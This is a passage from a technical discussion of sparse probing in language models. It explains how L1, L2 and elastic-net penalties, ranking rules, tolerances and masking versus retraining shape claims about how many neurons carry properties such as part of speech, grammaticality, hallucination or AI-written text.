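The solver determines whether an L1 probe has any zero weights. Coordinate descent produces them directly, setting a weight to zero whenever the neuron's contribution falls below a threshold. *Evaluation of Forensic Data Using Logistic Regression-Based Classification Methods* explains that the widely used glmnet package works this way.

Ordinary gradient descent almost never sets a weight to exactly zero, even with an L1 penalty. With step size η, the L1 term moves each weight toward zero by ηλ per step, however small the weight already is. The weight of a useless neuron therefore overshoots zero and keeps oscillating within about ηλ of it. Counting the nonzero weights of such a probe on BERT's 768-dimensional hidden state would give 768 at almost any λ, although most of the weights might be negligible. A solver that applies the lasso's threshold after each gradient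 step can set those weights to exactly zero.

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* trained its elastic-net probe with gradient descent. It sorted the neurons by absolute weight and took the top ones that together made up a chosen percentage of the total, rather than relying on exact zeros. Weights near zero do not affect a list made this way, but its length depends on both the chosen percentage and the penalty.

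## Choosing the penalty strength and counting neurons

A probe gives every neuron a weight, so the number of neurons a property seems to be localized in depends partly on the rule for turning weights into a count. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Fahim Dalvi and colleagues introduced a procedure that trains an elastic-net probe, ranks the neurons by weight, and counts how many from the top are enough. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues automated it in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). Both studies treat each coordinate of the hidden state as a neuron. Later studies of language models adopted the procedure, though the models in these two papers are long out of date.

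### From weights to a ranking

A part-of-speech probe has a separate set of weights for each tag, such as noun or determiner. Dalvi and colleagues combine them into one ranking as follows:

1. For each tag, sort the neurons by absolute weight.
2. Take the top neurons that together hold 1 percent of the tag's weight mass, meaning the sum of its absolute weights.
3. Put the neurons chosen for any tag at the start of the ranking.
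4. Raise the percentage in small steps to 100, adding the newly chosen neurons at each step.

According to the documentation of NeuroX, the toolkit that contains the released code, the order of neurons within each step is arbitrary. Every tag contributes at least one neuron to the first step, so with 44 tags, the first 44 places may have no meaningful order. A "top ten" taken from such a ranking may be a random draw from a larger group.

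Antverg and Belinkov observed that the algorithm gives every tag the same number of places in the neuron ranking. If ten neurons matter for one tag and two for another, each tag gets five of the first ten places, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. Antverg and Belinkov instead ranked neurons by their mean absolute weight across tags, which worked better in their early experiments.

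Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, found the opposite with a similar alternative. They kept 20 percent of BERT's neurons and set the rest to zero. The trained probe tagged 90.2 percent of words correctly when they chose the neurons tag by tag, but only 67.9 percent when they chose by weight magnitude alone. The way of combining tags can therefore greatly affect accuracy even when the probe and its penalty stay the same.

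### The 25 percent rule

Dalvi and colleagues judged whether a tag was focused or distributed by counting the top neurons that held 25 percent of its weight mass. In translation models with about 2,000 neurons, the count was several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives, fewer than ten for the end-of-sentence mark, and only a couple for months of the year.

For comparison, 2,000 equal weights would give a count of 500, and 2,000 weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero would give about 190. A count of several dozen therefore means the weights are fairly concentrated. But the count also depends on the penalty. The table gives the number of neurons that hold 25, 50 and 75 percent of the weight mass in an L2 probe on the toy layer with one exact carrier and 99 noisy neurons.

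| λ | 25% of mass | 50% of mass | 75% of mass | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 45 | 73 | 0.992 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 0.990 |

Under the 25 percent rule, the signal is in one neuron at λ = 0.01 and in 18 at λ = 0.1, although the two probes are almost equally accurate. At λ = 0.01, moving the threshold from 50 to 75 percent changes the count even more.

Comparing tags within one probe is safer than comparing two probes, because all the tags share the same λ. But a rare tag has few training examples to outweigh an L1 penalty, so months may have ended up with only a couple of neurons partly because they are rare. Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, since determiners are very common and Durrani and colleagues found in 2023 that as few as 10 neurons captured them. A determiner is easy to recognize from the word alone, which may be why so few neurons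 suffice.

### Why accuracy does not choose the penalty

Researchers usually choose a penalty strength by the probe's accuracy on held-out data. Dalvi and colleagues tried nine values each of λ₁ and λ₂ on English part-of-speech tagging. Part of their grid is below, with accuracy in percent.

| λ₁ (L1) | λ₂ = 0 | λ₂ = 10⁻⁵ | λ₂ = 10⁻³ | λ₂ = 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.01 | 94.01 | 93.71 | 80.51 |
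| 10⁻⁵ | 93.41 | 93.40 | 93.09 | 80.31 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 90.87 | 90.87 | 90.66 | 78.81 |
| 10⁻³ | 82.80 | 82.80 | 82.71 | 67.00 |
| 10⁻¹ | 14.30 | 14.30 | 14.30 | 14.30 |

Of the 81 pairs of L1 and L2 penalties in the full grid, 24 give accuracy within one point of the unregularized probe's. Some of these pairs have no L1 penalty, and others have an L2 penalty 100 times as strong as the L1 penalty. Accuracy rules out strong penalties here but hardly distinguishes between weak ones, and the unregularized probe scores best.

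The team set both penalty strengths to 10⁻⁵ in every experiment, aiming to balance individual neurons and correlated groups with little loss of accuracy. The aim is reasonable, but it meant deciding in advance how far the weights should spread, which is part of what the neuron count is supposed to measure.

A penalty strength such as λ₁ = 10⁻⁵ means little without the exact loss. The formulas in these papers sum the prediction error over all training words, whereas the code in NeuroX averages it over each batch. With 500,000 training words, λ₁ = 10⁻⁵ in an averaged loss is as strong as λ₁ = 5 in a summed one.

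The code also uses the L2 norm, ‖w‖₂, where the formulas use its square. Its documentation says this makes no difference because λ can absorb the change, which is true if λ is tuned separately for each probe. A penalty of strength λ₂ on the plain norm has the same slope as one of strength λ₂/(2‖w‖₂) on the squared norm, so the same λ₂ acts as a weaker squared penalty on a probe with larger weights. Both strengths default to zero, so running the code without setting them trains an unregularized probe with Adam for ten epochs.

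### Masking and retraining

Dalvi and colleagues ranked the neurons and tested the ranking in two ways. In masking, they kept the trained probe unchanged and set all but the selected neurons to zero in the test data. In retraining, they fitted a new probe on the selected neurons alone. The table shows the results for English part-of-speech tags in the translation model, where the probe on all neurons scored 93.5 percent.

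| Neurons kept | Top, masked | Bottom, masked | Top, retrained | Bottom, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| 15% | 78.3 | 17.9 | 90.5 | 84.8 |
| 20% | 84.1 | 21.5 | 91.2 | 87.2 |

The bottom tenth of the neurons scores 15.8 percent with masking and 80.6 percent with retraining. The masked score is low mostly because the ranking puts the neurons with the smallest weights at the bottom. With only those neurons left, the probe relies almost entirely on its constant terms and gives nearly every word the same tag. The strongest penalties in the grid above eliminated the probe's weights and gave a similar accuracy of 14.3 percent.

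Masking also understates how well the top neurons perform, since they score 69.8 percent with masking and 89.1 percent with retraining. Training sets all the weights together, so the weight on one neuron partly compensates for other neurons that masking removes. Setting a neuron to zero also shifts the probe's output for every word if that neuron's average is far from zero.

Masking therefore measures how much one particular probe relies on the selected neurons, which depends strongly on the penalty. Retraining tests whether the neurons carry the information, which is what a claim of sufficiency requires. The 2018 paper took the gap between top and bottom neurons under masking as evidence that the ranking was correct, and the retrained scores as evidence that information is distributed, though skewed toward the top neurons. The retrained scores do support that second conclusion, but much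 of the accuracy they recover may come from recognizing words, since giving each word its most frequent tag scores 91.6 percent, higher than any of the retrained subsets.

Averaged over four tasks, the top tenth of neurons beat the bottom tenth after retraining by 25.5 points in the language models that the team trained for comparison, and by 12.8 points in the translation models. The paper suggests that translation models distribute information more, but adds that the difference could be due to architecture, since the translation models read text in both directions and the language models in only one. A one-directional model with layers of the same size also has half as many neurons, so a tenth of them is a smaller set.

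### A search that rewards separation

Durrani and colleagues considered choosing the penalty by hand cumbersome and error-prone, so in 2020 they replaced it with an automatic search. For each pair of strengths, they computed the score

S(λ₁, λ₂) = α(A_t − A_b) − β(A_z − A_l).

Here A_t is the trained probe's accuracy with only the top 20 percent of neurons unmasked, and A_b is its accuracy with only the bottom 20 percent unmasked. A_z is the accuracy of an unregularized probe on all neurons, and A_l is the accuracy of the regularized probe. α and β are both set to 0.5. The second term is there because a very strong L1 penalty selects a few focused neurons but ruins the probe's accuracy.

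With equal values of α and β, the search accepts a one-point loss of accuracy whenever separation rises by more than one point. Suppose the unregularized probe scores 96 percent. A weak penalty might give A_l = 95.8, A_t = 70 and A_b = 40, so that S = 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 14.9. A strong one might give A_l = 90, A_t = 88 and A_b = 15, so that S = 0.5 × 73 − 0.5 × 6 = 33.5. The search would choose the strong penalty, although its accuracy is almost six points lower than the weak penalty's.

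The score favours penalties that move the weight into the top 20 percent of neurons, but concentrating it further does not in itself raise the score. Once all the weight lies in that top fifth, masking the other neurons changes nothing, so A_t equals A_l. A_b is then the accuracy of a constant guess, g, and the score reduces to A_l − (A_z + g)/2, which depends on the penalty only through accuracy. The team describes 20 percent as arbitrary, but fixing it saved them from repeating the search for every possible size of neuron set.

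At the penalties the search chose, BERT's probe scored 90.2 percent on part of speech with the top fifth of neurons unmasked, 28.5 percent with a random fifth and 16.9 percent with the bottom fifth. The 2020 paper concludes from these gaps that the rankings are correct. But the search selected for a large gap between top and bottom, so that gap is weak evidence about the network. In the 2023 study, Durrani and colleagues instead retrained BERT's probe on a random 5 percent of neurons, and it scored 94.1 percent, far above the 28.5 percent for a random fifth without retraining.

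The 2023 description of the search is somewhat unclear about what the score measures. The text defines A_t and A_b by masking, but the pseudocode trains new probes on the top and bottom neurons. Retraining shrinks the gap between A_t and A_b so much that the two versions could easily lead to different penalties.

The 2020 search covered four models and four tasks. ELMo has recurrent layers, and T-ELMo is a version with transformer layers, like BERT's. XLNet has the same number and size of layers as BERT but learns to predict words in varying orders. Semantic tagging labels words by meaning, for example as a location or an event, and chunking marks where phrases begin and continue. CCG supertagging describes each word's syntactic role in detail. The table gives the chosen λ₁ and λ₂.

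| Task (number of tags) | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (44) | 10⁻³, 10⁻² | 10⁻³, 10⁻² | 10⁻³, 10⁻³ | 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ |
| Semantic tags (73) | 10⁻³, 10⁻² | 10⁻³, 10⁻² | 10⁻³, 10⁻³ | 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ |
| Chunking (22) | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³, 10⁻³ | 10⁻³, 10⁻² |
| CCG (1,272) | 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ |

One of the paper's main conclusions is that part of speech needs fewer neurons than syntax. But in BERT, XLNet and ELMo, the L1 penalty was 100 times as strong for part of speech as for CCG. A stronger L1 penalty favours a shorter list of neurons, so it may have widened the difference. The tasks also influenced the choice of penalty. If a task needs many neurons, a strong L1 penalty reduces accuracy more, and the search will select a weaker one. CCG probably needs more neurons than part of speech because it has 1,272 tags to tell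 apart. Running both tasks over the same range of penalties would show how much of the difference remains.

### The accuracy tolerance

For the final count, Durrani and colleagues retrained the probe on the top 1 percent of neurons, then the top 2 percent, and so on, until its accuracy was within a set tolerance of that of a probe trained on all neurons. They used a tolerance of 0.5 points, and also a tolerance of 2 points for applications where speed matters more. Each cell gives the count at 0.5 points, then at 2.

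| Task | BERT (9,984 neurons) | XLNet (9,984) | T-ELMo (7,168) | ELMo (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400, 250 | 400, 250 | 430, 215 | 368, 153 |
| Semantic tags | 400, 250 | 400, 400 | 716, 286 | 307, 307 |
| Chunking | 1,000, 600 | 1,000, 600 | 860, 430 | 983, 614 |
| CCG | 1,500, 698 | 1,500, 734 | 2,365, 716 | 1,014, 675 |

Loosening the tolerance from 0.5 to 2 points cuts T-ELMo's set for CCG from 2,365 neurons to 716, or from 33 to 10 percent of the model. At the strict tolerance, T-ELMo seems to distribute syntax far more widely than the other three models, but at the loose one all four need about 700 neurons. The two semantic-tagging counts that do not change may be errors. XLNet's 400 neurons, for example, score 92.6 percent at the strict tolerance and 90.9 at the loose one.

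The neuron count depends so much on the tolerance because accuracy usually rises very slowly once a probe has most of the useful neurons. In the toy layer of 99 equally noisy neurons, a probe needs 66 neurons to come within 0.005 of the full layer's R², 33 to come within 0.02, and 16 to come within 0.05. If the layer also has an exact carrier and the ranking puts it first, the count is 1 at all three tolerances. How the count changes with the tolerance is therefore more informative than any single count.

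Small differences between counts may also come from the step size, since one percent of the neurons is about 100 in BERT but 31 in ELMo. In 2023, Durrani and colleagues reported that BERT needed about 5 percent of its neurons for part of speech at a tolerance of 1 point. The 2020 study had found 4 percent at the stricter tolerance of 0.5, although a looser tolerance should never require more neurons, all else being equal.

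The penalty can affect the count again during retraining. The 2023 pseudocode trains each small probe with the λ values that the search selected for the full set of neurons. A smaller set needs larger weights to produce the same output, so the same λ penalizes it more. In the toy layer of ten identical copies, an L2 probe at λ = 1 explains 99 percent of the variance from all ten but only 75 percent from one, even though that copy contains the whole signal. It takes five copies to come within 0.02 of the full layer's share of variance explained. Tagging accuracy is less sensitive to the penalty because halving every weight and constant term doesn't change the most probable tag, but the penalty can still inflate the count.

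A small count does not show that the ranking found special neurons either. In the 2023 study, a random 5 percent of XLNet's neurons came within 1.0 point of the full model on part of speech, so this random set would also have passed with a tolerance slightly above that.

### Is XLNet localized and BERT distributed?

In the best-known comparison from their 2020 study, Durrani and colleagues concluded that XLNet localizes linguistic properties while BERT distributes them. The two models needed the same total number of neurons for each task at the strict tolerance, but XLNet had fewer neurons per tag. The researchers took this to mean that XLNet's neurons tend to serve a single tag each, while BERT's tags share neurons.

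The search chose the same L1 strength for XLNet and BERT on part of speech, semantic tags, CCG and chunking. The L2 strengths also match, except on chunking, where XLNet's is ten times BERT's. A stronger L2 penalty spreads weight across neurons, so it should have made XLNet look more distributed.

The same λ may not penalize every probe equally. With λ₁ = 10⁻³ and λ₂ = 10⁻², the probe on the 2018 translation model scored 81.8 percent, about 12 points below its unregularized accuracy, while BERT's probe scored 96.0 percent. The data and training also differed, but the scale of the activations is a likely reason for the gap. The translation model's hidden-state coordinates lie between −1 and 1, so the same λ probably penalizes its probe more strongly.

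XLNet and BERT may also differ in the scale of their activations. If a few of BERT's neurons vary much more than the rest, a probe can use them with small weights, and many tags may share them. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) compared the neuron rankings for both models on part of speech before and after standardizing the activations. Standardizing changed which layers the top neurons came from, and the paper concludes that probing studies need to account for normalization.

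Evidence from retrained probes depends less on how the weights are distributed. The accuracies below are from Durrani and colleagues (2023), who kept 5 percent of the neurons for the first two tasks and 10 percent for chunking.

| Task and model | All neurons | Top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, BERT | 96.16 | 95.92 | 94.12 | 93.20 |
| Part of speech, XLNet | 96.19 | 96.49 | 95.19 | 91.20 |
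| Semantic tags, BERT | 92.11 | 92.18 | 90.01 | 90.00 |
| Semantic tags, XLNet | 92.68 | 92.72 | 90.37 | 88.80 |
| Chunking, BERT | 95.09 | 94.99 | 92.57 | 91.60 |
| Chunking, XLNet | 94.15 | 94.62 | 91.63 | 92.35 |

There is little sign that XLNet is more localized than BERT at the level of whole tasks. If each task's information were in only a few XLNet neurons, random sets of neurons should do worse in XLNet than in BERT. On part of speech they do better, losing 1.0 point compared with 2.0 in BERT, and on the other two tasks the losses are about equal. The bottom neurons do worse in XLNet on part of speech and semantic tags, but better on chunking. XLNet may still separate individual tags more cleanly, which these scores do not measure.

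The difference is much clearer after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned both models to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and retrained part-of-speech probes on the bottom 5 percent of neurons. These probes reached 94.6 percent accuracy in BERT but 10.3 percent in XLNet. Probes on the top 5 percent of XLNet's neurons still reached 94.7 percent.

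The penalty may influence which neurons come last in the ranking, but it cannot remove information that a retrained probe could use. The fine-tuned XLNet must therefore have many neurons with almost no usable information about part of speech. Most of these neurons are probably in its upper layers, where probes on single layers also lost much of their accuracy. This is strong evidence that information is localized by layer, but not that each property has its own few neurons.

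### Fixing the settings in advance

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by settling the procedure before seeing any counts. They should state the loss in full, including whether it sums or averages the error and whether it squares the L2 norm. They should also put the activations on a common scale and use separate data to choose λ, rank the neurons and measure final accuracy.

Accuracy on validation data can then set an upper limit on the penalty. A common rule in statistics is to choose the strongest penalty whose validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. With an elastic net, one has to fix the ratio of λ₁ to λ₂ first, because otherwise "strongest" is ambiguous. If the separation between top and bottom neurons will later serve as evidence, it should not influence the choice of penalty.

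It also helps to repeat the count at every penalty that gives nearly the same accuracy, such as the 24 pairs in the 2018 grid. If the count stays between 15 and 25, the penalty matters little, but if it ranges from 5 to 300, no single number describes the network. To compare two models, one can count neurons in both over the whole range of penalties and check whether the difference persists at equal λ and at an equal loss of accuracy.

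The tolerance should be larger than the noise in the accuracies. On 2,000 test words, an accuracy of 95 percent has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a tolerance of 0.5 points could stop the count almost anywhere on the flat part of the curve. A weight-mass threshold has no natural scale, so it is safer to choose two or three values in advance and use all of them.

Retraining the probe is the better test for counting neurons, with λ either retuned for each set size or too small to matter. Random sets of the same sizes should go through the same steps, including tuning, so that any advantage of the selected neurons comes from their ranking.

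## Comparing penalties on the same network

When two probes with different penalties are trained on the same activations and labels, any disagreement between them comes from the method, not the network. Few studies make this comparison. In the broadest, Fan and colleagues used six methods to rank the 768 hidden-state coordinates in each layer of BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa.

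Three of the rankings order neurons by their weights in an L1, L2 or elastic-net probe, always with a penalty strength of 0.01. The fourth, the probe-free ranking of Antverg and Belinkov, uses the difference between a neuron's average values for words with and without the property. The fifth ranks neurons by how closely the words that push them above a threshold match the words that have the property. The sixth adds neurons one at a time with a Gaussian classifier. Each probe had to separate words with one tag, such as plural noun, from an equal number of other words chosen at random.

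### Different neurons, similar accuracy

Fan and colleagues compared the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from each ranking. They define overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. (Their formula for pairs of methods omits the division, but the overlap they report for random sets, below 3 percent, fits the divided version.) In BERT, the L1 and elastic-net sets overlapped by up to 64 percent on part-of-speech tags. The L2 set overlapped with any other method's by at most 29 percent. For sets of 30, a 64 percent overlap means about 23 shared neurons, and 29 percent means 13 or 14.

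The disagreement also appears outside grammar. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found that at most a quarter of the feedforward neurons an L1 probe selected also ranked at the top of an L2 probe.

Fan and colleagues then trained new probes, without a penalty, on the selected neurons alone. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over part-of-speech tags and all of BERT's layers.

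| Ranking | 30 neurons | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 probe | 95 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| L1 probe | 93 | 95 | 95 | 96 |
| Probe-free | 92 | 94 | 95 | 96 |
| Threshold matching | 91 | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| Random | 81 | 86 | 89 | 92 |

A researcher using an L1 probe would therefore name largely different neurons from one using an L2 probe. Both sets predict the tag fairly accurately, and far better than 30 random neurons, so neither is the only set that can do so.

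Fan and colleagues suggest that the L2 probe's top neurons may be redundant copies rather than the most predictive ones. The L2 set has the highest accuracy at every size, which is evidence against this. Fan and colleagues also argue that retrained probes favour rankings that come from probes. That may explain why the probe-free ranking does worse, but it cannot explain the gap between L1 and L2, because both rankings come from linear probes. The gap may arise because an L1 probe gives substantial weight to only a few neurons. If it uses 15, the order of the rest is close to arbitrary, so half of its top 30 are little better than random.

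Fan and colleagues write in their abstract that the methods share over 60 percent of their top neurons. Only the closest pairs come near that figure. L1 and the elastic net share 64 percent, and the elastic net and the probe-free ranking share 66 percent. A method's average overlap with the others ranges from 9 percent for the Gaussian classifier to 27 percent for the probe-free ranking, with a mean of about 20 percent across the six methods.

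### The reversal in the last layer

Fan and colleagues combined the methods' rankings into a consensus list, in which a neuron earns more points the higher each method ranks it. They then scored each method by how much its top neurons overlap with those on the consensus list. The scores below are for part-of-speech tags in the middle layer (6) and the last layer (12).

| Ranking | BERT, 6 | BERT, 12 | RoBERTa, 6 | RoBERTa, 12 | XLM-R, 6 | XLM-R, 12 |
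|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 probe | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Elastic-net probe | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| L2 probe | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Probe-free | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

In BERT's middle layer, the L1 probe is much closer to the consensus than the L2 probe. In the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R, the L2 probe is much closer. On semantic tags, the L2 probe is closer in the last layer of all three models, and in every layer the team tested in RoBERTa and XLM-R.

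Fan and colleagues suggest the high correlation between neurons in these last layers as a possible explanation. When neurons are near-copies of each other, an L1 probe picks among them arbitrarily, so its choice often differs from those of other methods. The L2 probe and the probe-free ranking both tend to place the whole group near the top.

A change in activation scale could produce the same reversal. When the two classes are equally large, as they were here, the slope of the logistic loss at zero weight is proportional to the difference between a neuron's two class averages. A very strong L2 penalty keeps all weights near zero, where they are proportional to these slopes, so the L2 ranking becomes identical to the probe-free ranking. If activations are smaller in the last layer, a penalty of 0.01 is effectively stronger there, which would pull the L2 ranking toward the probe-free one and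 leave the L1 probe using fewer neurons. Telling the two explanations apart would require standardizing the activations and repeating the comparison at several values of λ. The 29 percent overlap was also measured at only one penalty strength and could be much higher at another.

### Agreement between methods as evidence

Fan and colleagues use the consensus because nobody knows which neurons are the right ones. They assume that a neuron is more likely to be informative if several methods find it. This assumption is reasonable if the methods make independent errors, but Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can form a "lobby" and skew the consensus.

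The L1 and elastic-net probes are closely related, because their losses differ by a single term. The L1 sets had an average overlap of 24 percent with the other methods' sets, compared with 18 percent for L2. If L1 and the elastic net typically overlapped by close to their maximum of 64 percent, removing the elastic net from the comparison would lower L1's average to about 14 percent and L2's to about 15 percent. This rough estimate suggests that L1's lead may come entirely from its similarity to the elastic net.

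The elastic net trains a classifier and the probe-free ranking only subtracts averages, but both favour neurons with large values, so their high overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose neuron A averages +2 for plural nouns and −2 for singular ones, with a standard deviation of 4 within each class. Neuron B averages +0.5 and −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the values follow normal distributions, A alone classifies 69 percent of nouns correctly and B alone 84 percent. The probe-free ranking still puts A, the less accurate neuron, first, because its averages differ by 4 and B's by only 1. An L1 probe also gives weight to A first as the penalty falls from a high value, because the loss has a steeper slope with respect to A's weight when both weights are zero.

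Fan and colleagues also tested a variant of the probe-free ranking that divides each difference by the neuron's range of values, and the results suggest that scale matters in practice. With this change, the consensus score fell only slightly in BERT's first layer, from 0.50 to 0.46, but it fell from 0.58 to 0.33 in RoBERTa's last layer and from 0.50 to 0.25 in XLM-R's last layer. Much of the agreement in the RoBERTa and XLM-R layers may therefore be about which neurons have large values.

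The same caution applies to agreement across datasets. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, Antverg and Belinkov used the probe-free ranking and found that 70 of the top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish were also in the top 100 for French. Two random sets of 100 would share about 13 on average. The overlap may show that the model reuses neurons across languages, but a neuron with a wide range of activations would also tend to rank high in both.

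Disagreement does not show that a method is wrong either, since two equally accurate L1 probes on the toy layer of ten copies may share no neurons.

### Encoded and used information

Antverg and Belinkov compared the probe-free ranking with an elastic-net ranking and the Gaussian ranking, and paired each with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier. The linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking for small sets of neurons, but with its own elastic-net ranking for larger sets. The weights of a probe trained on all 768 neurons are therefore an unreliable way to choose the ten best neurons.

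In these experiments, the type of intervention mattered as much as the neuron ranking. Setting the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 to zero made only 1 percent of the model's predictions wrong, but shifting the same neurons produced the right word in the wrong gender in 37 percent of predictions. Someone who tried only zeroing would have concluded that the model does not use these neurons.

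The table shows how often the shift produced the right word with the wrong value in the last layer of two multilingual models. The number of neurons at which the effect levelled off is in brackets.

| Attribute | Multilingual BERT, elastic net | Multilingual BERT, probe-free | XLM-R, elastic net | XLM-R, probe-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 46% (30) | 35% (50) | 19% (50) |
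| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 40% (80) | 33% (60) | 33% (40) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 33% (120) | 30% (120) | 31% (70) |

Across all the attributes and layers that Antverg and Belinkov tested in multilingual BERT, the probe-free ranking did better than the elastic net in 19 of 24 cases. In XLM-R it did better in 11 and tied in 5. They conclude that the probe-free ranking tends to select neurons that the model uses, and that a probe can predict accurately from neurons the model doesn't use. The Gaussian method supports the second point well, since it was highly accurate on small sets of neurons, but intervening on the neurons it selected had weak effects.

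The first point is less secure because the intervention favours the probe-free ranking. It shifts each neuron by a multiple of the difference between its class averages, starting at 8 for the top neuron and decreasing down the ranking. The probe-free ranking sorts neurons by that same difference, so it produces the largest total shift for any given number of neurons. An elastic-net ranking may select neurons that the model uses just as much but that this intervention barely shifts. A fairer test would shift every set of neurons by the same total amount. The multiple of 8 also takes neurons far beyond their usual values, where the model may behave in ways it never does on real text.

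Some results hardly depend on the ranking. In layer 2 of CamemBERT, a French-only model, ten neurons from any of the three rankings were enough to change grammatical number in about half of the predictions. This is much stronger evidence of localization than a short list of weights, because the ranking methods make different assumptions and the result is a change in the model's output. It does not show that the ten neurons are unique or that they encode only number.

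### Neuron counts chosen in advance

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, asked whether grammaticality is distributed or localized. They took 50,000 sentences and made an ungrammatical version of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained linear probes to separate the two kinds from the hidden state at the last token, in six models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters.

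To look for localization, they joined the hidden states of all layers into one long vector and proceeded as follows:

1. Choose a target share of neurons: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5 percent.
2. Adjust the strength of an L1 penalty until the number of nonzero weights is within 5 percent of the target.
3. Train a new L2 probe on the selected neurons, with its penalty strength tuned on validation data.
4. Repeat step 3 on 30 random sets of the same size and average the results.

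The selected neurons worked well on a standard test of grammatical knowledge that the probes had not trained on, even when the set contained only 0.01 percent of the neurons, or about ten. The random sets also captured part of the signal but fell further behind as the sets shrank. Wang and colleagues infer from the random sets that the signal is distributed across most layers, and from the selected sets that grammaticality can potentially be localized to a handful of neurons.

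These statements are compatible because a few strong neurons among many weaker ones would produce this pattern, as in the toy layer with one exact carrier and 99 noisy neurons. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) reports a similar result for hallucination, where the advantage of selected feedforward neurons over random ones shrank as the sets grew from 4 to 256 neurons.

The figure of ten neurons reflects the experiment's settings rather than its results. At 0.01 percent, the procedure selects about 4 neurons in the smallest Llama model and 16 in the largest Gemma model, because the Gemma model has more neurons. At 0.5 percent, it selects about 160 and 750. The experiment measures how well a probe performs with a given number of neurons. It would need an accuracy criterion to determine how many neurons the property requires, and an intervention to test whether the model uses them.

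The two penalties also suggest different locations. L2 probes on single layers were most accurate around the middle of each model, for example at layer 11 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The neurons selected by the L1 probe were spread over many layers but concentrated in the last layer. Wang and colleagues report standardizing the activations for the single-layer L2 probes but do not mention doing so for the L1 probe. If the L1 probe used raw activations and these are larger in the last layer, it could have selected more neurons there even if that layer's signal was not the clearest.

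#### AI-written text

In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) trained L1 and L2 probes to distinguish human writing from the output of six text generators. The probes' input was BERT's hidden state at the special token that begins each text, which gives 9,216 coordinates across 12 layers. The L1 probe selected neurons, and the L2 probe, trained on all 9,216 coordinates, served as the detector for later tests.

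For each generator, the researchers trained the L1 probe on 15 splits of the data and kept the neurons selected in at least 12 of them, which left 45 to 62 neurons. A probe on these neurons alone was 86.5 to 97.2 percent accurate, depending on the generator, compared with 90.5 to 98.8 percent for the full L2 probe. The number of neurons kept here also depends partly on a setting, because the researchers chose the penalty strength that gave the most stable selection, provided that each probe selected at least 50 neurons.

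Blicharz and Grunwald then tested the selected neurons by intervention. Copying the neurons' values from an AI-written text into a human-written one changed the L2 probe's decision in 1 to 8 percent of cases, at least ten times as often as copying the values of random neurons. Replacing the selected neurons' values with their averages left the L2 probe's accuracy largely intact. They conclude that the selected neurons are sufficient to drive the probe's decisions and that the signal is "redundantly distributed".

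Both interventions change the L2 probe's input but not BERT's computation. An L2 probe spreads its weight widely, so replacing about 70 of its 9,216 inputs will have a limited effect however BERT encodes the signal. In the toy layer with the exact carrier, replacing the carrier with its average would hardly affect an L2 probe at λ = 1, even though no other neuron carries the whole signal. The finding of redundancy may be correct, but the L2 penalty could have produced the same result. Training a new probe without the selected neurons would be a better test.

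Comparisons between generators are more reliable because every L1 probe used the same penalty and the same BERT model. BERT's last layer contained 30 to 36 percent of the selected neurons for generators with instruction tuning (training to follow requests), but less than 14 percent for the two without it. The penalty alone is unlikely to explain this difference.

#### Other ways to decide the answer beforehand

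Using the same type of penalty does not make neuron counts comparable. For hallucination, the L1 probes of Cavus and colleagues kept ten neurons or fewer, while those in *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) kept between 1,619 and 3,806.

The conclusion can also depend on the criterion for "localized". In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), L2 probes on layer 52 of Qwen 3.5 27B predicted the difficulty of a planning task. Probes on the 50 most selective neurons had larger errors than a probe on the full layer, and the study concludes that the signal is not concentrated in a sparse subset beyond what the full layer captures. But the 50 neurons contain no information that the full layer lacks, so their probe can have a lower error only if the larger probe overfits. A signal could be highly concentrated and still fail this test. It would be more informative to measure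 whether the 50 neurons predict nearly as well as the full layer, and how much better they predict than 50 random ones.

### Sparse representations of numbers

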